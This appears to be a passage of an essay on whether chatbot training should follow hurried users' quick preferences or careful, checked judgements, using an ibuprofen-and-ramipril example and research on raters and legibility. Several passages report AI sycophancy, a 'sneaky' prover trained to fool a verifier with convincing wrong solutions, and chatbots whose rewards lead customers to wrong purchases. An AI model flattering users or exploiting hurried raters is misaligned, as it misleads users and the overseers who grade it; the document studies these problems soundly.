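A user who picks answer A, takes the ibuprofen and feels better has expressed a preference. If the kidney warning would have changed that choice, the user also had a second preference that nobody recorded. Research on reading and training can show how often the two preferences differ, but not which one a developer should try to satisfy.

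A developer could use at least three standards. The momentary standard is what the user picks at the time, with whatever attention they give. By this standard, A does well with hurried users. The informed standard is what the same user would pick if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This standard rules out A for someone taking ramipril. The third standard, endorsed haste, is how people would want a chatbot to treat them when they are in a hurry, if they thought about it beforehand. Most would probably ask for a short answer that leaves out nothing dangerous, which describes C better than A or B.

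### What a choice in the moment reveals

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could assume the guest enjoyed them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, even though the host would have seen the same thing.

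Their subject is social media. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective side benefits from the items until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. If an item is worth v to the reflective side on average, and the user's time is worth W per item elsewhere, then

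expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Gain to the reflective side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the user's gain and the other almost eliminates it. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even if it wants to help its users. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because people can press the button for a useful answer or for a flattering one.

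Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, but economists disagree about this. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider someone who picks one option when choosing in advance and the other when the moment comes. The earlier choice may be the better guide because it is free of temptation, or the later one may be, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't tell which from the choices alone. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, they accept that the answer may be ambiguous.

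A slow choice therefore doesn't count for more than a quick one just because it is slow. Anyone who holds the careful-reader view needs a specific reason to distrust the quick choice.

### Grounds for setting a choice aside

Bernheim and Rangel offer such a reason. People sometimes misunderstand their options when they choose, because they notice only a few of them, forget a relevant fact or misjudge the consequences. Bernheim and Rangel call these choices suspect and would not count them as evidence of what is good for the person. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with what the person chooses under better conditions.

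Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes from this that the visitor wants to be hit by a car. How the visitor crosses when paying attention to the traffic is better evidence of what they want.

The user who picks A is in a similar position. They think they are choosing between a short and a long version of the same advice, when the short version could harm them. Bernheim and Rangel discuss evidence from brain scans but think simpler evidence can be enough, such as a test showing that the person overlooked critical information. For the ibuprofen pair, a developer could show the kidney warning to people who chose A and ask whether they still preferred it.

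Many quick choices would pass the same test. Someone who prefers C to B because C is shorter has understood the difference, and more reading time would not reveal a mistake. If a rater who takes longer prefers B for its advice about heat packs, that is a difference of taste, and the rater's taste has no special authority.

A defender of the matching view might reply that hurried reading is the normal case, so hurried choices should count for more. Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar rule, under which a person's usual choice overrides the exceptions. One of their objections is that people may choose well only in a rare situation, for example when someone has presented the information clearly.

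### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have a more ambitious version of the informed standard. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which reprints a 1986 essay, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, so milk would make things worse and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Roughly, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek in Lonnie's actual situation.

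The words "in Lonnie's actual situation" matter to the dispute about raters. A fully informed version of the person with the sore back would learn nothing from a warning about ACE inhibitors. But they know their real self will stop reading after 20 seconds, so they would want that self to receive C rather than B. Under Railton's standard, then, a good answer must allow for the user's hurry. A careful rater who rewards whichever answer they personally found most thorough is using a different and worse standard.

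A common objection to theories of this kind is that a fully informed person would be so unlike us that we might learn little about our own good from their wishes. Railton partly avoids this by asking what the informed self would want for the actual one. The objection is also less serious for most chatbot answers, where we can imagine a user who is only slightly better informed. The person with the sore back needs only one more fact, which a pharmacist could supply.

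Railton also gives the matching view some support. He expects people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, other things being equal, because they learn from experience. In his story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy some 7-Up because the brand is familiar, and feels much better the next morning. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why they help.

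This kind of learning is less reliable when a choice is less directly linked to its result. Users' verdicts should therefore count for a lot on whether an answer wasted their time or its code ran, but for much less on whether it put their kidneys at risk.

### Why skimming can be sensible

Supporters of the matching view can also draw on rational inattention, the theory behind Xing's model of raters. If attention takes effort, a user may sensibly decide that the rest of an answer isn't worth reading, and it then seems odd for a developer to insist that the rest matters.

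Suppose that finishing an answer takes 30 more seconds, and that one answer in 200 contains something near the end that would save the reader half an hour. Finishing every answer would take 30 seconds each time and save nine on average, so the user is right to stop early. But when the end of an answer does matter, the user still loses half an hour. They chose to skim based on what answers usually contain, without knowing what this one contained, so their choice shows only that the sentence they missed was unlikely to be important to them.

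Saving time is a sensible reason for each user to skim but a poor one for a rater, whose work can benefit many readers. If 1,000 users each spent the extra 30 seconds, they would use more than eight hours in total. A rater might find the buried sentence in five minutes and reward an answer that puts it first.

Users can skim safely only if most answers have little of importance hidden in them. In this example, reading to the end becomes worthwhile once more than one answer in 60 contains something worth half an hour. If raters skim too, training may produce more answers with serious omissions or buried warnings. The rate could then pass one in 60 without users noticing, and they would keep skimming.

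### Wanting a short answer that someone has checked

A manager asks a trusted colleague to read a 60-page contract and summarise it in five lines. The manager doesn't want a longer summary, but would be angry to learn that the colleague had stopped after six pages because the manager would have stopped there too. These wishes are consistent because the five-line limit applies only to what the manager has to read. The colleague's job is to make it safe for the manager to read only those five lines.

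This is the strongest case for endorsed haste as a standard, because it respects the user's wish to read little without taking that wish as permission for everyone else to do the same. It is still a guess about what users would say, but developers could test it by asking them.

Bernheim and Rangel raise a problem for any standard based on choices about choices. Such a choice is just another choice, usually made at a distance from the event. We would need a further justification to give it the final say, and a still higher-level choice would need justifying too. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for blunt criticism on Monday and wants comfort on Thursday hasn't shown that Monday's preference is the real one.

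The problem is most serious for flattery. A novelist may read every word of a flattering review of their draft and enjoy it. If they are about to send the draft to publishers, the flattery hides something they need to know, so their approval is suspect. If they only want encouragement after a bad day, they may have misunderstood nothing, and it isn't clear that anyone should overrule them.

The objection is weaker for a buried fact like the kidney warning. The informed standard already gives a reason to distrust the choice of A, so the argument doesn't need to give the user's earlier wishes a higher status. A standing request for short answers can also be suspect. A user who makes it in the mistaken belief that someone has checked the answers has misunderstood what they asked for.

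### The charge of paternalism

Adults are entitled to decide how much to read and which risks to take. A developer that trains on a pharmacist's verdict instead of users' own choices could seem to be deciding what is good for them. The developer also has commercial and legal reasons to be cautious, and may present that caution as concern for users.

Patient raters could do harm by rewarding lectures and warnings that few people need. Bernheim and Rangel reserve paternalism for extreme cases, such as dementia, in which most or all of a person's choices are suspect. Even then, they suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. A busy adult with a sore back is far from such a case.

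But telling someone a fact doesn't override their choice. A user who reads C can still take the ibuprofen, knowing the risk. The rater who prefers C is also relying on the user's own aims, since the user wants healthy kidneys. If anything, leaving the warning out restricts the user more, because they can't weigh a risk they haven't been told about.

This reply supports including facts that the user would be upset to have missed, which is less than some supporters of the careful-reader view might want. It does not justify adding advice about heat packs just because the rater thinks people should take better care of their backs, or withholding a dose because someone might misuse it. A reasonable test is whether the user would complain if they learned what the shorter answer had left out. Most people would complain about the missing kidney warning, but few would complain about the missing heat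 pack advice.

A nurse may already know about the interaction and find the warning tiresome. But at four words a second, the warning sentence in C takes the nurse only about seven seconds to read, a short delay that is worth accepting to protect readers who don't know. Ten such warnings would take more than a minute, and the nurse's complaint would then be much more reasonable.

### Preferences that people make up on the spot

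All three standards assume that a preference exists, either in the moment or on reflection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that this is often false. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. People who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

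The researchers divide ratings into four kinds. Some come from people with no real opinion. Some express a preference the rater has just put together from whatever came to mind. Some are measurement errors, as when a rater misunderstands the task. The rest express genuine preferences, which should stay much the same over time and under different wordings, and should predict what people do.

The researchers looked for the first three kinds in cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In a dataset called PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical, the researchers attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to preferences made up on the spot, and classed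 only one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

Those figures cover only inconsistent ratings and depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. A rater may also use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next without changing their mind about which of two answers is better. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time. But one rater gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

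Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. The inconsistencies also didn't simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

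This is awkward for both the matching view and the careful-reader view. A developer who copies users' quick preferences may be copying the effects of wording and layout, while a rater who deliberates for five minutes may be constructing a more elaborate preference instead of discovering one. One PRISM rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. With more time, the rater might consider both possibilities, but that would not determine how much each should count.

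The argument has much less force against judgements of fact. Whether ibuprofen is risky with ramipril doesn't depend on how anyone words the question, and people's preference for healthy kidneys is very stable. The careful-reader view is therefore strongest where a verdict combines a checkable fact with an aim that nearly everyone shares. On matters of taste or contested values, a developer could have the same raters judge some pairs twice, once quickly and once slowly, and see which verdicts last. If neither the quick nor the slow verdicts last, neither set is a good target for training.

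### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that put users' real interests above momentary approval, while warning against paternalism. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes what a user immediately wants from the user's final goals and long-term wellbeing. For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should mention any others it notices, though it need not fix them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work.

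Askell and colleagues consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection", which is close to the standard of endorsed haste. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can respect that. They also warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest at the expense of their long-term interest. Yet they call moralising disrespectful, and they don't want Claude to give overly cautious advice out of fear of liability or of overwhelming the user. Both A and an answer full of needless warnings would fail their test.

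The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on users' control. OpenAI wants to maximise their autonomy within safe limits, and prefers defaults that they can override, even implicitly, partly to avoid being paternalistic. For example, a user who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or just code that runs. OpenAI classes incorrect medication doses as errors, and its remedies for errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. So users can decide how much explanation they get, but a wrong dose is an error whatever they prefer.

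Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's standards, which *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes, the assistant should not agree to everything and could politely push back when a request went against the user's best interests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise. In April 2025, the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet these standards. This is partly because a written standard can influence training only through the people or systems that grade answers, and a hurried rater often can't tell whether an answer served the user's longer-term interests.

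## Limiting the reading time but not the checking

Hurried raters are poor judges of whether an answer is right, but they provide good evidence of what a hurried person takes from it. A developer can therefore limit the raters' reading time and use them only for that evidence, while someone with time and reference books checks whether the answer is right.

### A timed reading scored against a checked decision

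For the ibuprofen question, the procedure could go like this:

1. A pharmacist, with no time limit, works out what different users should do. Someone on ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, should ask before taking any ibuprofen. Someone on amlodipine, a different kind of blood pressure drug, can usually take it for a few days.
2. A rater receives one of these situations ("you have a sore back and take ramipril") and sees a single chatbot answer for 20 seconds, after which it disappears.
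3. The rater says what they would do next and how sure they are.
4. The developer compares the rater's decision with the pharmacist's, and the answer earns a reward if they match.

The rater never says which answer they like. If raters read four words a second and follow what they have read, the results are as follows:

| Answer | Ramipril, 20 seconds | Ramipril, 60 seconds | Amlodipine, either time |
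|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| B | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Right |

Suppose half the users take each drug and, in each group, 60% read for 20 seconds and 40% for 60 seconds. Answer A then leads to the right decision 50% of the time, B 70% and C 100%. This scoring meets the requirements of both the matching view, because B gets no credit for a warning that hurried readers never reach, and the careful-reader view, because A gets no credit for reassuring someone on ramipril. The rater also reads one answer at a time, as a user does, so a 20-second limit gives both the same time per answer.

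The cost is moderate because the pharmacist checks each decision only once, no matter how many answers the developer tests. At $15 an hour, 20 seconds of reading and 20 seconds of deciding cost about 17 cents. Reading 100 answers six times each would cost $100, plus $15 for 15 minutes of the pharmacist's time at $60 an hour. Having the pharmacist spend five minutes on every answer would cost $500.

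But if answer C also gave a dangerous dose of paracetamol, nobody would notice unless one of the decisions depended on it. A chatbot trained this way might learn to put the tested fact first and neglect everything else, so the developer would have to vary the decisions and still pay someone to read a sample of answers in full.

Raters' own knowledge can distort the scores too. A former nurse would avoid ibuprofen with ramipril whatever A advised, so the developer needs a comparison group that decides without seeing any answer. Raters who expect a test may also read more attentively than users. Many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no correct decision to score against.

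### The glance in advertising law

US advertising law separates the same two questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertisements, said in a 1983 policy statement that a claim or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers' choices and is likely to mislead those who act reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline.

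The FTC uses the glance to determine what an advertisement has told people, but it looks at evidence to determine whether that is true. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. When the two sides dispute what an advertisement conveys, they can present copy tests, in which consumers look at the advertisement and then answer questions about its message. These tests resemble the second and third steps of the procedure above.

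If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC also asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. By that standard, A misleads people on blood pressure tablets, because its plain yes leaves out an exception that would change what many of them do. B is harder to judge, because its warning is in ordinary type in the same paragraph, and someone asking about two medicines might reasonably be expected to read that far.

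The standard forbids misleading people, so it gives little help in choosing between two honest answers, and an answer that conveys nothing could pass.

### Solutions that a person can check in 45 seconds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a time limit to measure how easy a model's work was to check. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, then gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge whether each written solution was correct. Contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told they might not have time to read everything. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

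At first, a model was rewarded only for reaching the right final answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where people most need to be able to check its solutions.

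The remedy was a game between two models. A small one, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, is trained to write solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. A new verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

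For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch. If V is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is right. If V is positive, the reward is V for a solution that fits the role and −V for one that doesn't. With some invented scores, the helpful role works like this:

| Solution | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|
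| Right and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and convincing | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong and slightly convincing | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 |

Surprisingly, the last two rows show that a correct solution the verifier scores as unconvincing is penalized more than a wrong one it scores as slightly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this because training worked better when being convincing came first. A developer of a medical chatbot might not want to put being convincing ahead of being correct.

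Over successive rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as the solutions of the starting model, which had solved far fewer problems. But the new model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the two models at 60% and 80%, respectively.

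In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training for approval had the opposite effect and made people worse at spotting errors. The results probably differ partly because, in the prover's training, an answer key decided whether a convincing solution gained or lost reward. Each new verifier also trained on the tricks that had fooled earlier ones. The hurried contractors only tested the result of training, so the prover could not learn to exploit their haste.

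Kirchner and colleagues also report that contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. Their finding that rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, without the answer key, did not make solutions significantly easier for people to judge comes from the same pilot.

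The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one fairly easy set. The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned every setting, so better settings might have helped in both cases.

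They suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only to be correct, and a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation. A single model trained in the older way got 22.3%. The translated solutions also became shorter and better structured. These were small, old models, and the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

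For the ibuprofen question, a first model could work out everything in B and a second, the translator, could turn it into C. With a maths problem, it is easy to check that the translator has kept the answer by comparing two numbers. With medical advice, the exceptions are part of the answer, and a rewrite could keep the dose but drop the warning, so someone would still have to check for that.

### Rewarding what readers come to believe

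A chatbot often has only moderately good evidence for what it writes, whereas a maths solution is right or wrong. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases the reward on how well an answer prepares its reader for that uncertainty. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then receives a related question and, relying only on the paragraph, divides 100% among the possible answers. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gives the correct answer.

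Suppose a chatbot makes a claim of a kind that it gets right 70% of the time, and there is only one alternative. The average reward depends on how sure the text makes the reader:

| Reader's confidence in the claim | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 99% | −1.39 |

Conveying exactly 70% gives the best score, the one closest to zero. A hurried rater who likes a confident tone would pick the version in the last row, which scores worst because it sometimes leaves the reader certain of something false.

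Asking people for forecasts throughout training would have been slow, so Band and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 in place of human readers and trained a smaller model to imitate its forecasts. Both models had to forecast without using prior knowledge of the topic. The researchers then trained Llama 2, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, it learned to express confidence by imitating summaries of eight of its own attempts at each topic. These summaries gave a high percentage to claims that appeared in most of the attempts. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the forecast reward.

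In a test on 1,008 trivia questions, human readers' forecasts were about as accurate with this model as with one trained for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions, medical questions and short biographies, none of which had been part of the training.

Two of the published examples show how calibration can help or hurt the reader. When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the model trained for accuracy stated that it was a machine gun. The calibrated model gave that answer a 25% chance, the "Maxim gun" 50%, and the correct answer, a silencer, 25%, so its reader at least learns that the answer is uncertain. When asked which gene is most often mutated in Tay–Sachs disease, the first model named the right one without hedging, while the calibrated model gave the same gene only 70% and left its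 reader in needless doubt.

People may also infer different probabilities from the same words. The confidence that crowdworkers inferred from the calibrated paragraphs had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.99 for paragraphs that stated everything flatly. Much of the reward therefore depends on how closely the simulated reader matches real ones.

The calibrated text is also slow to read. A phrase such as "I estimate with 75% likelihood that" takes a second and a half at four words a second, so eight of them would take 12 of a hurried reader's 20 seconds. Band and colleagues did not vary the reading time, but a developer could collect the forecasts after 20 seconds of reading. Hedges that left too little time to read the answer would then lower the reward, while a short "I'm not sure" in the right place would raise it.

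The reward also covers only the questions that someone thinks to ask. Band and colleagues used trivia questions because they are plentiful and have known answers. The forecasts would be useful for the ibuprofen answers only if one of the questions was about the kidneys.

### Rating an answer after seeing where it leads

People who rate an answer right after reading it have to predict how it will turn out, partly from the answer itself. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets raters see the consequences before rating the answer.

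The main test simulated a shop where only the chatbot knows the features of three products. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and asks the chatbot about it before deciding whether to buy. With immediate feedback, the customer then compares the service with that of a second shop. With hindsight feedback, the customer learns whether the product has the feature before making that comparison. A language model played the customer during training. In a separate check with 30 people for each of ten scenarios, the model chose the same shop as most people in all ten.

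The researchers also scored how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price that would have met the need divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots:

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
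| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's actual result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

In their immediate ratings, people scored the two chatbots almost equally, although one often led customers to buy the wrong thing. Reading the conversation for longer would not have helped, because the facts they needed were not on the screen. The result supports the careful-reader view that a check is needed, but suggests that the check has to use outside information.

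Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes do not need to be very accurate, because the outcome of a purchase does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. In one test, the simulator was the small model being trained. Its predictions were worse, but customers' average result was still positive, at 0.12, compared with −0.71 under immediate feedback.

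The method fails when the outcome doesn't reveal something important. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one at $950 as the only suitable option, though a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer would find that the racks adjust and never learn about the cheaper machine. Similarly, a rater who learns only that the user's back feels better has no reason to wonder whether paracetamol would have been safer.

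Rare harms are also hard to capture in ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 people on ramipril who follow answer A damages their kidneys. If each rater sees one simulated outcome, 199 in 200 see the back pain improve and give A 5 out of 5, while one sees the kidney damage and gives it 1, for an average of 4.98. If paracetamol works slightly less well and C averages 4.9, A still scores higher. A five-point scale can't capture how bad the damage is, so raters would need to see the size of the risk, or the developer would need to give serious harm far more weight than a low rating does.

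### One score for correctness and another for readability

A simpler design uses two scores. A person with 20 seconds scores how easily an answer gets its point across, and someone with reference books scores whether it is correct. Yilmaz and colleagues proposed something similar for search engines, judging effort separately from relevance. The two raters should be different people, because a single rater's view of the style could easily affect the mark for correctness. In the 2023 experiment on assertive answers, a confident tone made people notice fewer errors.

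The developer then has to combine the scores. The marks below are invented and are out of ten. In the last column, an answer earns credit for readability only if it scores at least seven for correctness.

| Answer | Correctness | Readability | Sum | Sum with readability doubled | Readability, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 9 |

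Adding the scores together lets enough style make up for a dangerous omission, and A ranks above B once readability counts double. Making correctness a requirement prevents this whatever the weights. C ranks first under every rule, so the choice of rule matters most when the chatbot hasn't yet produced an answer like C.

Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward of this kind in their maths game. A solution that fitted its role received the verifier's score, and any other received a fixed penalty. Training went worse than with the reward described earlier. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the maths. They did not test the result on people, and they may not have found the best settings. An ordinary chatbot has no sneaky role, so the same problem may not arise, but the experiment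 is not evidence that the condition works well.

A strict condition also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful, because a wrong answer that passes is then judged only on readability. Checking is also the expensive part. At the same wages as before, a developer could have raters score all 100 answers for readability and send only the 20 most readable to the pharmacist, which would cost $108 instead of $508. However, those 20 might all resemble A.

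### AI graders that read to the end

Language models could do much of the checking more cheaply. A model can read all of B in a moment and has no pay target to meet. But careful reading doesn't remove a model's bias toward certain kinds of presentation.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as graders. In some pairs of answers, both had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. A fair grader would call these a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Newer models may behave differently.

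On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the models are biased and that markdown isn't really much easier to read, but two people and 30 pairs are weak evidence. Someone with 20 seconds to read might also benefit more from headings than those two people did, so a developer should measure the benefit with timed readers before correcting for the bias.

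As graders, the two Gemini models and Llama tended to prefer an answer that was nearly three times as long as another but no better. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five recognised truncated answers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A developer using Llama or either Gemini model to check the ibuprofen answers could reward B's advice about heat packs, as some patient human raters might.

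Soumik prompted model graders to fill in a rubric, reason step by step and judge each pair twice with the order reversed, and counted disagreements between the two judgments as ties. This raised Claude's agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, far less than a human rater costs. But the human choices were preferences, so agreeing with them doesn't mean a grader is right about the facts. To check facts, a grader would need a source to compare the responses against. The developer could also remove the responses' formatting before grading.

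A developer could also use an AI grader in place of the hurried reader, showing it only the first 80 words of an answer and asking what the user should do. The grader's training probably covered ramipril and ibuprofen, so it would need the same instruction to ignore prior knowledge that Band and colleagues gave their readers, and it might not follow it fully. Also, some people don't stop at word 80 but scan ahead for whatever concerns them.

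## Which uses of AI favour quick judgements and which favour careful ones

Having raters check answers costs more than collecting their quick preferences, so a developer has to decide which uses of AI need checking. The decision depends mainly on how much time users save with an answer they can skim and how much harm its extra errors cause.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a skimmable answer saves 40 seconds per reading but adds a 2% chance of an error that the reader doesn't notice. Over 100 readings, it saves 4,000 seconds and causes two such errors on average, so it is worthwhile only if each error does less harm than losing 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. In general, the break-even harm per error is the time saved per reading divided by the added chance of an unnoticed error. Getting an actor's name wrong usually does less harm than losing 33 minutes, while missing a tax deadline may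 do much more.

A developer should measure the time a short answer saves against the best alternative, not the longest one. Answer A on ibuprofen is 23 words shorter than C, which saves each reader about six seconds. If, as before, half the people who ask take ramipril and one in 200 of those damages their kidneys by following A, then A harms one reader in 400. Those 400 readers together save 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes, so A is better than C only if kidney damage is less bad than losing 40 minutes.

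Errors that users notice also cost time, but usually less. Suppose a shorter answer saves 40 seconds but adds a 10% chance of an error, and a user who notices the error loses a minute fixing it. The break-even cost then depends heavily on how many errors users notice:

| Share of errors that users notice | Break-even cost of an unnoticed error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 29 minutes |
| 98% | 4 hours 44 minutes |

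Besides the harm an unnoticed error could do, it matters whether the user can see an error and undo it. Quick feedback helps with both, because a fault that appears within seconds is easier to trace and fix than one that appears after months. Experts can also recognise errors that novices would miss.

It also matters who bears the harm. Someone who skims advice about another person's treatment saves their own time and risks the other person's health, so their willingness to skim doesn't show that the risk is worth taking. They may also have less reason to check. *Is That Clear?* cites earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile.

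### Bad advice under time pressure

Hurry can itself reduce the share of errors that people notice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a short reason, which participants could check against the rules.

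In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could continue after it ran out. Some saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, while others saw it only after answering and could then change their answer. The table shows the results without and with the countdown. An inferior medicine counts as half right, and bad advice means a wrong or inferior recommendation.

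| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, the countdown made people follow bad advice much more often, but their accuracy fell by only three points. Most of the advice was good, so following it more often probably helped on other puzzles. The change was therefore hard to see in average accuracy, as it was in Rahbariasl's experiment.

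With the countdown, showing the advice first rather than afterwards saved 14 seconds per puzzle but lowered accuracy by two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, showing the advice first adds one wrong prescription for every 700 seconds saved, or about 12 minutes. That trade would be acceptable in a game but not in an emergency room.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with a countdown in alternate blocks. People who started without a countdown sped up when it appeared and stayed fast after it disappeared. Practice may explain some of this, but Swaroop and colleagues think people learned a quick way of doing the task and kept to it. A rater who has spent months working against a timer may therefore keep rushing when a project allows more time, so a developer may need separate raters for careful work.

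### Quick look-ups and voice answers

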